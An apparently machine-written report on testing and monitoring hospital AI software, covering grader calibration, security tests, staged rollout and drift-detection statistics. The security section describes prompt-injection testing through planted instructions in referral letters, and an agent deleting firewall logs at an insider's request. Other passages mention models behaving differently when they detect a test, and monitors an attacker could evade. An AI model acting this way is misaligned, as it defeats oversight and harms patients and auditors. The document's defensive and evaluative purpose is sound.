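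Before relying on a grader, the hospital should compare its verdicts with those of people on the same notes, and measure how well the people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable AI behaviour, six people each labelled 30 responses. The study's grader agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.71 for the grader and 0.76 between people, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. This adjustment matters most when failures are rare. If 95% of notes are good, a grader that approves everything will agree with people 95% of the time, but its kappa will be 0.

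A grader can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other, as measured by kappa, and still be poor. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a grader to classify, in four categories, what a model did with its claim after a user disagreed. Kappa was 0.52 between grader and human and 0.54 between two humans, and the paper concluded that much of the difficulty lay in the categories. But on responses where the two humans agreed, the grader matched them only 44.9% of the time, so it also made mistakes that they did not share. Reducing the categories to two, kept or dropped, raised that figure to 85.2%. The hospital might likewise do better to ask whether a note gives a wrong allergy than to ask for a quality score from one to four.

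Clinicians are an imperfect standard too. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues write that two physicians commonly differ by 30–40% or more in a rating task, so the hospital could have two clinicians label each note separately and a third settle the differences. The same researchers warn that model graders tend to favour long answers and their own model's writing, and prefer a grader from a different model family.

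Even a fairly good grader gives a misleading raw score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a grader that approves 90% of good answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of bad ones (its specificity). If 90% of the hospital's notes are good, this grader approves 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 84% of them. If only half are good, it approves 60%. The true share can be recovered with a formula from 1978:

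true share = (approved share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first case this gives (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.90, as it should.

A grader's errors also make differences between versions look smaller. With this grader, a real fall from 70% to 67% appears as a fall from 72% to 70.2%. Detecting it with unpaired runs would take about 10,000 runs of each version instead of 3,750.

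The hospital has to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from notes that clinicians have labelled, and this may take more work than the grader saves. Suppose about 90% of notes are good and the hospital wants to estimate that share to within five percentage points. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, clinicians would have to label about 435 randomly chosen notes, even if the grader scored an unlimited number. Without a grader, they could reach the same precision by labelling about 140. With a grader that was right 95% of the time on both good and bad notes, they would have to label only about 90.

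A weak grader therefore saves no work in a single test, but it may save work over several versions of the system if the grader's error rates stay the same. The correction still works when the share of good notes changes, but it fails if a new version makes mistakes that are harder to spot. The hospital should keep the grader on one version, since graders can change during live use, and have clinicians label a fresh sample whenever the notes change noticeably.

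### Speed, load, cost and malformed input

The hospital also requires an alert to reach the nurse within one minute of the reading that triggered it. An average delay can hide failures. If 94 of every 100 alerts arrive in ten seconds and the other six take ten minutes, the average is about 45 seconds, but 120 of the month's 2,000 alerts miss the one-minute limit. A better requirement is that 95% of alerts arrive within a minute, with a separate maximum delay for the slowest 5%.

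The evaluation guidance from ISO/IEC (2024) lists response time and capacity under "performance efficiency", and a deployer has to test them together. Suppose the hospital has 1,500 patients on its wards and nurses take readings every four hours. Software that can process 40 readings a minute can easily handle the average of about six, but if nurses do each round within half an hour, 50 arrive every minute and a queue builds up. After four minutes, new readings wait more than a minute, and the last ones wait seven and a half. The load test should therefore reproduce the busiest half-hour of the day, with some margin.

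Availability is harder to test in advance. Availability of 99.9% allows 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and 99% allows more than seven hours. During those seven hours, the hospital would miss an average of 20 alerts, four of them true. No short test can confirm either figure, so the hospital has to put the promised availability in the contract and measure it later. Staff can, however, test how the ward handles a failure by disconnecting the software on one ward and checking that nurses get a clear warning and start scoring patients by hand.

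Cost per task should include the work that the system creates. If each note costs two cents to write, 2,000 notes a month cost $40. If a nurse earning $50 an hour spends ten minutes on each of the 1,600 false alerts, those alerts cost about $13,300. Doubling the price of each note would add $40, while 10% more false alerts would add about $1,300.

The last group of non-functional tests uses malformed input. The hospital can enter a temperature in Fahrenheit, leave out a blood result, send the same reading twice or date a reading in the future. When the software cannot calculate a risk, it must show that there is no score, because treating a missing result as normal would make the patient appear safe.

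### Security tests

The sample-size arithmetic above helps little against an attacker, who can search for an input that works and repeat it. If an attack succeeds once in 200 tries on average, somebody who tries 200 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Security tests therefore have to check limits that hold regardless of what the model writes.

OWASP, a community project on software security, ranks the main risks for applications built on language models. The top three in 2026 are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) says the ranking draws on thousands of real incidents. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* contains test cases for all three.

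Prompt injection means giving a model instructions that its operator did not intend, often by hiding them in material the model reads. If version 2 reads referral letters, anyone who can send the hospital a letter can try this. Testers can write letters about invented patients and include a harmless instruction, such as to end the note with a particular word. If the word appears, text in a letter can control the note. The hospital then has to assume that a harmful instruction could work too, and limit what the software can access and do.

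To check for data leakage, testers can give the invented patients unique names and log in as staff who have no right to see those patients' records. They then search the notes, the logs and whatever the software sends to the provider. The software fails if a name appears even once where it should not.

Tests of access rights start with a list of everything the system can read or change. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with US, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies, gives examples of permissions that are too broad, such as letting an email assistant write to any inbox. The agencies also warn about systems that check permissions only at start-up. A tester can look for this problem by withdrawing a permission while the system is running and checking whether the next attempt to use it fails.

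An agent needs further limits because it acts on its own. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad write access to install security updates. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. An acceptance test should include requests like this, and the system should pass only if its access controls block the action. A refusal from the model is not enough, because a differently worded request might succeed.

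The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. If the hospital's provider offered a version 3 that ordered blood tests by itself, using it would be hard to square with that advice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers an agent unready if the organisation "cannot understand, monitor or contain" its actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The Australian directorate later advised human approval for high-impact actions and more autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature, in guidance reproduced in GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. For version 3, that could mean a doctor confirms every order at first.

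### Releasing in stages, with a way back

Software that passes all of this should still be released in stages rather than to every ward at once, starting with a month-long silent run on live data. This run tests whether the live data feed works, which a replay of old records cannot do. If sensitivity was 80% in the replay and is 65% in the silent run, results may be arriving late or in an unexpected format. The silent run also provides the baseline for harm in the monitoring record.

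The results of silent running are harder to interpret for an update, because nurses are still acting on the old version's alerts, which distorts the labels. The hospital can still compare how many patients each version flags and have clinicians review the patients that only one version flagged.

In the second stage, a few wards with about 10% of the patients start using the alerts. In a month, these wards have 1,000 patients, 200 alerts and 50 deaths or emergency transfers. The software is expected to prevent five of these events, but the count varies by about seven by chance, so this stage cannot show whether the software helps. It can reveal pages that go to the wrong phone or arrive during a shift change. If none of the 200 alerts is misdelivered, the hospital can rule out a misdelivery rate above 1.5% with 95% confidence. The hospital should assign the alerts by ward rather than by patient,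 because a nurse who gets alerts for only half her patients may check the others less often.

The hospital extends the alerts to the remaining wards only if the results stay within limits it set beforehand. It also needs a tested way to return to the old version. While only a few wards depend on the new version, staff should restore the old one at a quiet hour, time how long it takes, and check that open alerts are preserved. The old version may fail to read data that the new one has saved, and a rehearsal can reveal this before staff have to switch back for real. Somebody on every shift, including nights, must have the authority to order the switch back.

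Rolling back an agent is more complicated, because restoring the old software does not cancel the blood tests that the new software ordered. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* calls for kill switches, rollback and a return to the last known safe state. The hospital would have to include finding and cancelling the agent's recent orders in any rollback rehearsal.

### How a test set loses its value

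Test cases become outdated as the hospital's patients and treatments change. Each year, the hospital can add a recent month of cases and drop the oldest. It can then run the current version on both the old and the updated set, so that it can compare new scores with old ones.

A test set also becomes less reliable the more often the hospital uses it to choose between versions. If the hospital tried ten versions that all had a true sensitivity of 80%, and their errors were unrelated, the best would score nearly 83% on 500 events by luck. The effect would be smaller in practice because versions tend to miss the same patients, but the hospital should still confirm the best version's score on new cases.

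Providers should not see the test cases. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a company engineering its product to pass a known test. According to NAAIMES, some language models also behave differently when cues in the input suggest a test, and their output may not mention it.

ISO/IEC's testing specification treats it as essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically once a system is in use. If the hospital reruns the test cases it kept every month, it may detect that the provider has replaced the model without notice. The rerun cannot detect a change in the patients, because the cases stay the same.

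## The statistics of drift: what can be detected with and without known outcomes

To detect a change in its patients, the hospital has to look at live data. It sees the system's inputs (the readings) and outputs (the alerts) immediately but has to wait for the outcomes, so it would like to judge accuracy without them. This is impossible without further assumptions, which the hospital cannot fully check until the outcomes arrive.

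### Three kinds of drift

Let X stand for everything the software reads about a patient, and Y for the correct answer, here whether the patient deteriorates. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination, and it splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) is the mix of readings, and P(Y|X) is the risk for a patient with given readings. P(Y) is the share of patients who deteriorate, and P(X|Y) describes what the readings of such patients, and of the others, look like. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, use these terms to define three changes:

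- **Covariate shift** is data drift on its own. P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. The hospital admits more old people, but any given set of readings is as dangerous as before.
- **Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. An outbreak makes more patients ill, and they look like earlier patients who were ill.
- **Concept drift** is a change in P(Y|X), as in the earlier example of the low oxygen reading. The strict definition keeps P(X) fixed, though Guan and colleagues note that both may change in practice.

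Label shift usually changes P(Y|X) too, which is why the share of alerts that were true fell when the invented hospital took in healthier patients. Real changes can also fit none of the three definitions. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of an epidemic, which changes how many people are ill, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change their symptoms.

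### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

Suppose there are two possible situations at the hospital. Its patients have the same readings in both, so the software produces the same alerts, but different patients deteriorate in each.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Alerts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| True alerts | 400 | 300 |
| Events without an alert | 100 | 200 |
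| Positive predictive value | 20% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |

No monitor that sees only inputs and outputs can tell these worlds apart, and the proof is short:

1. The monitor decides whether to raise an alarm from the inputs, the outputs and perhaps some random numbers of its own.
2. The software computes its outputs from the inputs. If P(X) is the same in both worlds, inputs and outputs together also have the same distribution in both.
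3. The probability of an alarm is therefore the same in both worlds.
4. If the hospital has tuned the monitor to raise a false alarm in at most 5% of months in world A, the monitor will detect the loss of accuracy in at most 5% of months in world B.

Neither more data nor a better statistic would help. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that even someone who knows the old joint distribution and the new P(X) perfectly can determine an arbitrary model's new accuracy only if a further assumption narrows the new P(Y|X) to a single possibility.

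Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, checked this on 1.37 million loans. When he altered the outcomes and left the applicants' data alone, none of his label-free measures changed at all. The proof guarantees that result, so it mainly confirms that his code works. He also suggests that disagreement between two models can reveal concept drift, but it cannot if both models are fixed and use the same inputs, because they will disagree equally often whether or not the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. A second model could help if it had been retrained on recent outcomes or used an input that the first does not.

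Other theorists have reached the same limit. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) deals with detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs. If more inputs start to look unusual, ordinary cases may have drifted or foreign cases may have arrived, and without labels there is no way to tell which. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related result but stresses that it applies when any change is possible. Label-free guarantees are still available under the assumption of covariate shift, label shift or some other link between old and new data.

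The proof also does not rule out using evidence other than the inputs and outputs. For example, calls to the hospital's resuscitation team would provide some information about Y well before a clerk has classified every transfer.

### Drift that does no harm

Inputs can also change substantially without any loss of accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe two groups of cases whose measurements barely overlap, with centres four standard deviations apart. When the first group's share of cases falls from 70% to 30%, a comparison of the inputs would show a large change. But a model that divides the groups at the midpoint misclassifies 2.3% of each, so its overall error rate stays at 2.3%.

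Covariate shift can improve accuracy if the new patients are easier to judge. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A shift towards young adults would be harmless, because the training data included many of them and their risk is low and easy to predict, but a shift towards patients much older than any in the training data could be harmful. The size of the shift does not show whether it is harmful.

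### Measuring a change in the inputs

Banks often use the population stability index. The analyst sorts cases into groups and compares the share *q* in each group when the model was built with the share *p* now:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

If the share of the hospital's patients aged 75 or over rises from 30% to 40%, the index is

(0.40 − 0.30) ln(0.40 ÷ 0.30) + (0.60 − 0.70) ln(0.60 ÷ 0.70) = 0.029 + 0.015 = 0.044

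du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the customary reading, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. By that standard, a one-third increase in older patients is nothing to worry about, and their share would have to reach about 55% before the index passed 0.25. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2. These are rules of thumb, and neither cut-off takes account of how much accuracy depends on the variable in question.

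The index also depends on the number of cases and groups. If the hospital sorts patients into ten equal groups, chance alone produces an index of roughly 0.1 with 100 patients and about 0.001 with 10,000. If a group is empty in one period, the index is infinite.

Two-sample tests take the number of cases into account. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, it can compare the share of patients with risk scores at or below each value in March with the same share in April. With *n* patients in each month, the largest gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2 ÷ *n*). This threshold is 13.6 percentage points with 200 patients a month and 1.9 points with 10,000.

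Large samples therefore make trivial changes statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example with 100,000 bank clients, of whom 50% were men when the bank built its model and 50.5% are men now. The test gives a *p*-value of 0.15%, so the bank would reject the hypothesis that its clients are unchanged, though hardly anyone would consider the change important. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

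du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measures of size instead. The simplest is the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each group. It is 99.5% for the bank's clients and 90% for the ages of the hospital's patients. An overlap is easier to explain to a board than an index of 0.044, but somebody still has to decide how much is too little.

Most two-sample tests assume independent cases. A patient who stays five days and has readings every four hours contributes 30 similar sets of readings, and counting them as 30 patients will produce too many alarms. The hospital can avoid this by sampling one set per stay.

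### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

Many models attach a confidence to each output, meaning the probability that the output is correct. Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence, which starts from cases with known outcomes. The analyst finds the confidence level *t* such that the share of these cases below *t* equals the model's error rate on them. The share of new cases below *t* is then the estimated error rate for the new cases.

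In the hospital's acceptance test, the software made 1,600 false alerts and missed 100 patients, an error rate of 17%. The hospital therefore sets *t* so that 17% of the test patients fall below it. If 21% of this month's patients fall below *t*, the estimated error rate is 21%. The estimate combines all kinds of errors, which is a drawback here because software that never raised an alert would have an error rate of only 5%.

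The method assumes that confidence relates to correctness as it did before. The confidences are identical in worlds A and B, so the estimated error rate is 17% in both, although the true rate in world B is 19%. Garg and colleagues found the method two to four times as accurate as earlier ones on benchmark data, and say that it must fail for some kinds of shift.

A simpler estimate averages the predicted risks, but it requires them to be calibrated, meaning that 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% deteriorate. Models rarely stay calibrated in a new setting. Guan and colleagues describe a model trained where 10% of patients have sepsis and used where 20% do. If the shift is purely a label shift, each patient's true odds of sepsis are 2.25 times the model's predicted odds, so a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has a true risk of 36%.

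### Corrections that assume one kind of shift

If the hospital assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of patients has changed but the risk within each age group has not, it can reweight old results to match the new mix. Suppose that 600 of the 2,000 monthly alerts are for patients aged 75 or over and 25% of those are true, while 17.9% of the other 1,400 are. If half of all alerts are now for older patients, the expected positive predictive value is 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 17.9% = 21.4%. Reweighting fails for any kind of patient missing from the old data, because there are no old results to reweight.

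Label shift calls for a different correction, which Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, derive for any number of classes. It uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gave each output for each correct answer. Let *w*₁ be the new share of patients who deteriorate divided by the old share, and *w*₀ the same ratio for the others. The hospital's original table gives one equation for patients with an alert and one for patients without:

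0.04 *w*₁ + 0.16 *w*₀ = new share with an alert

0.01 *w*₁ + 0.79 *w*₀ = new share without an alert

Suppose alerts fall from 2,000 to 1,842 a month. The new shares are 0.1842 and 0.8158, and the solution is *w*₁ = 0.5 and *w*₀ = 1.026. The share of patients who deteriorate has halved to 2.5%, or 250 patients, which matches the healthier intake in the earlier example. The hospital can also work out, before any outcomes arrive, that only 11% of its alerts are now true. With two classes, this calculation is the same as the correction for an automated grader's errors.

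The estimate is rough, because a small change in the number of alerts implies a large change in the number of sick patients. Chance variation in one month's alerts alone gives a 95% range of about 130 to 370 patients. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes variants that use the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no outputs, including one based on maximum likelihood.

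Lipton and colleagues state three assumptions. First, P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs within each class, must be unchanged. This is plausible when diseases cause symptoms, but it is the assumption most likely to mislead. Second, the old data must include every class that occurs in the new data. Third, the confusion matrix must be invertible, which it is here unless the software flags sick and well patients equally often.

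Suppose alerts rise from 2,000 to 2,300 a month. Under label shift, the equations imply that 975 patients are deteriorating and that the positive predictive value has risen to 34%. But if a faulty blood pressure monitor is producing 300 extra false alerts, there are still 500 deteriorating patients and the predictive value has fallen to 17%. Garg and colleagues give a formal example of the same problem, in which any method that is right under covariate shift is wrong under label shift, and vice versa. Inspecting the blood pressure monitors can settle the question faster than statistical analysis.

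### How many outcomes settle the question

Once outcomes are available, the difficulty is chance. Suppose that the hospital's positive predictive value really has fallen from 20% to 15%, as in world B. A clerk checks a random 200 alerts each week. At a true value of 20%, the standard error of the weekly figure is

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 200) = 2.8 percentage points

The fall is less than two standard errors. If the hospital investigates whenever 30 or fewer of the 200 alerts are true, it will investigate needlessly in about 4% of the weeks before the fall and miss the fall in nearly half of the weeks after it. If the hospital uses all 2,000 alerts from a month, the standard error is 0.9 points. With an investigation limit of 17.5%, the chance of a needless investigation and the chance of missing the fall are then each below 0.3%. If the 20% baseline also comes from a single month, the difference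 between the two months has a standard error of 1.2 points, which is still small enough to detect the fall.

The choice of threshold also matters, as did the choice of pass mark in the acceptance test. The 15% threshold suggested at the start would miss a fall to exactly 15% in about half of all months.

A definite fall in measured performance still needs an explanation. It could be caused by concept drift, a healthier intake of patients, or staff preventing more of the events the software predicts.

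Where true labels are expensive, a deployer can collect a small set of them and use a second model to predict the rest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the small set to correct the second model's average error. Suppose a language model reads the records behind 1,800 alerts and classifies 14% as true alerts. On another 200, chosen at random, it classifies 13% as true alerts, while a clerk, whose labels are taken as correct, classifies 16%. The corrected estimate is 14% + (16% − 13%) = 17%. If the clerk and the model disagree on 14 of the 200, the standard error is about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the clerk's sample alone.

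The guarantee against false alarms holds however bad the second model is, because the true labels remove its bias, but a bad model makes the estimate less precise. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods that use no true labels. Those methods rely on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check, and they usually need many more cases.

### Checking every week

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run. Over 20 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) explains that a deployer who keeps applying such a test will eventually get a false alarm even from a perfectly stable model. This also happens, but more slowly, when the tests overlap because each one adds new data to the data already tested.

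The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% false-alarm rate among the tests. With 20 weekly tests, each gets 0.25%, and the hospital would investigate only if 24 or fewer of the 200 alerts were true. If the share of true alerts fell to 15%, the chance of detecting the fall in any given week would be about 14%, down from 55% without the correction. The correction also treats each week separately, even though several slightly bad weeks in a row are much stronger evidence than one.

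#### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the weekly shortfalls. The hospital expects 40 true alerts out of 200 if all is well and 30 if the value has fallen to 15%, so it uses the midpoint of 35. If *x* is the number of true alerts this week, the new sum is

S = max(0, previous S + 35 − *x*)

and the hospital investigates when S exceeds a limit. Good weeks bring the sum back to zero, so old successes cannot hide a new problem. With a limit of 15, weekly counts of 31, 33, 31, 32 and 31 give sums of 4, 6, 10, 13 and 17. The hospital investigates in the fifth week, although no single week reached the old limit of 30.

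The limit determines the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. The figures below are approximate and assume that the value falls to 15% all at once.

| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Single week with 30 or fewer true alerts | 23 weeks | 2 weeks |
| CUSUM with limit 8 | About a year and a half | 2 to 3 weeks |
| CUSUM with limit 15 | More than ten years | 4 weeks |

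Waiting an extra two weeks is worthwhile because it nearly eliminates false alarms. But these figures hold only if the baseline is known and the weeks vary independently. If the true baseline is 18%, the chart will raise many more false alarms.

#### Tests valid at any time

Newer tests give a guarantee that holds however often anyone checks the results. They are based on the idea of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each alert that the positive predictive value has fallen from 20% to 15%. A false alert multiplies the gambler's money by 0.85 ÷ 0.80 = 1.0625, and a true alert multiplies it by 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75. If the predictive value is still 20%, the average factor is 0.8 × 1.0625 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 1, so the gambler cannot expect to gain.

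Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability of the gambler's money *ever* reaching *c* times the starting amount is at most 1 ÷ *c*. A hospital that raises the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks after every alert for years. Statisticians call the gambler's running total an e-process. If the value is 15% from the start, the total reaches $20 after about 360 alerts on average. A fall half as large takes about four times as many alerts to detect, even with a bet suited to it. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves more generally that the expected delay is shorter when the change is more harmful.

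This test is slow to detect a fall that comes late. If the software works well for six months before the fall, the gambler loses nearly everything in that time and needs about 30 more weeks to win it back and reach $20. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard solution, which is to start a new test at every step and raise the alarm when any of them does. This no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it guarantees that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1 ÷ δ steps, where δ is the error level of each test. For a guaranteed average of ten years with weekly starts, a gambler must reach $520. That takes about 750 alerts, or nearly four weeks of reviews, which is similar to the CUSUM chart. The two are similar because the chart's sum closely follows the logarithm of the gambler's money, with a fresh start whenever the money falls below $1.

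Podkopaev and Ramdas's test works for any measure of error with a known maximum. It computes an upper limit for the error rate before release and a lower limit for the error rate since, with the lower limit valid at all times. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance that the deployer chooses, so harmless drift doesn't trigger it. The test works however the distribution changes while it runs, but it needs true labels, which may arrive late.

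If the error rate may keep changing, however, the test tracks the average error rate since release. If the hospital's software had an error rate of 17% for a year and then 27%, that average would take another year to rise by five points. Running separate tests with later starting dates reduces this delay. The starting error rate is also uncertain. In one simulation with 1,000 labelled cases, its upper limit was about 2.5 points above the estimate, so a tolerance of five points was in effect 7.5 points.

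#### Conformal martingales

Conformal test martingales apply the same betting idea to how strange each new case is. The monitor gives the case a strangeness score, such as the gap between the predicted risk and what happened. The case's *p*-value is the share of cases so far that are at least as strange. If nothing has changed, the *p*-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the gambler bets against this even spread. One simple bet, which favors small *p*-values, multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4 when the *p*-value is 0.1 and by 0.6 when it is 0.9.

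A standard martingale also raises an alarm for harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues therefore run two, one on the inputs alone and one on inputs and outcomes. When the first reacts, their method reweights earlier cases to match the new mix, so a mild shift towards younger patients causes no alarm. When only the second reacts, the method diagnoses concept drift, such as a new microbe that is especially severe in children. Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theory, which had omitted a necessary assumption, and report that the correction does not affect their experiments.

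The choice of score creates blind spots. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructed a shift that moved the average input by 20 standard deviations without triggering an alarm from the martingale. The missed shift was harmless because P(Y|X) had not changed and the predictions remained valid.

*Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) proves that, when cases are independent, no martingale based on a given score can detect a shift that leaves the distribution of that score unchanged. The paper demonstrates this with a model that recognises handwritten digits, using the model's confidence as the score and replacing the digits with letters that received matching confidences. The martingale did not detect the change, although the model was now classifying letters as digits. The paper warns that an attacker who knows the score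 could exploit this. A score designed for a particular shift can detect that shift, but the designer has to know what the shift will look like.

Farran's monitor also uses an e-process, to track calibration. On simulated data it detected drift about as often as the strongest alternatives, but took much longer when the drift affected only part of the input range. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) runs a betting test for each candidate threshold of a model and marks those whose error is too high. A hospital could use this to find which alert thresholds are still safe.

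### Separate tests for data and performance

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that clinical monitoring should consist of formal tests with stated error rates. They propose separate hypothesis tests for whether the data distribution has changed since before release and whether performance has fallen by more than a margin τ, which the deployer sets according to what matters clinically. In their scheme, a significant change in the data leads to a test of performance, and a loss of performance leads to a search for the patients it affects.

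The separation is sound, since harmless drift and invisible concept drift both exist. The order is riskier, because if the hospital tested performance only after a label-free test had found a change, it would never test it in world B. Dolin and colleagues include a test for concept drift, but it needs outcomes, and a hospital that has outcomes can test performance directly. It should do so on a fixed schedule, whether or not the inputs have changed.

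The scheme also tests whether the pattern of correct and incorrect outputs has changed across patients. This can find problems that don't change the average. Suppose the share of alerts that are true falls from 25% to 15% for patients aged 75 or over and rises from 17.9% to 22.1% for younger patients. The overall share stays at 20%, so a test of the average would miss both changes.

Dolin and colleagues consider three alternatives to hypothesis tests. Models that keep learning after release need frequent labels and are hard to audit because the version keeps changing. Bayesian methods that estimate when a change occurred depend on prior assumptions that hospitals rarely have good grounds for. Conformal methods, they argue, assume that the order of cases doesn't matter, which is unrealistic in a hospital, and cannot distinguish covariate shift from concept drift. Prinster and colleagues' method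 partly solves the second of these problems with conformal methods. The first also applies to hypothesis tests, since Dolin and colleagues assume that cases within each period are independent and come from a single distribution, an assumption they acknowledge. Their framework doesn't cover language models or effects on patients' outcomes.

Repeated testing is a more serious problem. A test that compares one period before release with one period after is valid for a single use, but a hospital will want to run it every month, and each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Dolin and colleagues mention methods that control false alarms across many simultaneous monitors, but the two-sample tests central to their proposal need such a correction or one of the sequential methods above.

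Their tests can also give false reassurance. They write that the hospital should "accept" the hypothesis of no serious loss whenever the evidence against it is too weak, and they recommend such tests for demonstrating sustained performance. But if 36 of 200 alerts (18%) are true, the result is compatible with a value of either 20% or 15%. To demonstrate that performance has held up, the hospital has to reverse the hypotheses, assuming that the value has fallen to 15% or lower and requiring evidence against that. With 200 alerts, the one-sided 95% lower limit is 13.5%, so the hospital can't rule out such a fall. With 360 true alerts out of 2,000, also 18%, the limit is 16.6%, so it can.

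## Experiments that test drift detectors and repairs

Statistical theory gives error rates for a detector under stated assumptions, such as that cases are independent. Experiments measure how detectors perform on data where those assumptions hold only roughly.

Most experiments that test drift detectors follow the same steps. Researchers train a model, set aside data that resemble the training data, and prepare other data with a known change, such as blurred images or a larger share of old patients. They give the detector samples of both kinds and record when it raises an alarm. The share of changed samples that trigger an alarm is the detection rate, and the share of unchanged samples that do so is the false-alarm rate. If the cases arrive in order, the researchers also measure the delay between the change and the first alarm. They have all the labels, so they can check immediately whether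 the model lost accuracy, which a deployer often learns much later.

### Early tests on images

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested drift detectors on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of animals and vehicles. They added noise, rotated and shifted images, or removed some of the images in one class. Most changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, and the detectors received between 10 and 10,000 new images.

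The best detector compared the model's own class probabilities, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each class and a Bonferroni correction. On average, it detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images, 65% with 500 and 79% with 10,000. The same tests on raw pixels detected 36%, 47% and 72% at the same sample sizes. Detection varied widely with the size of the shift. With 100 images, the best detector found 82% of the large shifts but only 14% of the small ones, and with 10,000 images it still found only 54% of the small ones.

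One alarm came from data that the researchers had not altered, because the sixes in the standard training set of digits lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. This difference did not reduce the model's accuracy.

To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish new images from old. They checked the model's accuracy on the images the second classifier most confidently identified as new. This required 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling the whole sample. A hospital could similarly have a nurse review the 20 patients who look least like last year's. That would show how well the software works on unfamiliar patients, but not its overall accuracy.

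### Hospital data

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a naturally occurring shift using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Ontario, and a model for detecting 14 conditions. Their detector compared samples of 500 images from different periods, using both the images and the model's outputs. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with some delay. Meanwhile, the model's average AUROC, the chance that it ranks a patient with a condition above one without it, hardly changed.

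Kore and colleagues conclude that performance is a poor guide to data drift, but a deployer could equally conclude that drift doesn't reliably indicate a change in performance. It is also uncertain whether the AUROC was really stable, because software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and the researchers warn that drift can affect such software too. Averaging can also hide losses. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the average measures moved by less than 3%, but the scores for individual conditions moved more.

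The same team varied the patient mix in samples of 4,000 images. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but for patients aged 65 or over it took 30% more. For men, it took 40% more, and with samples of 500 the detector missed even a 50% increase. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

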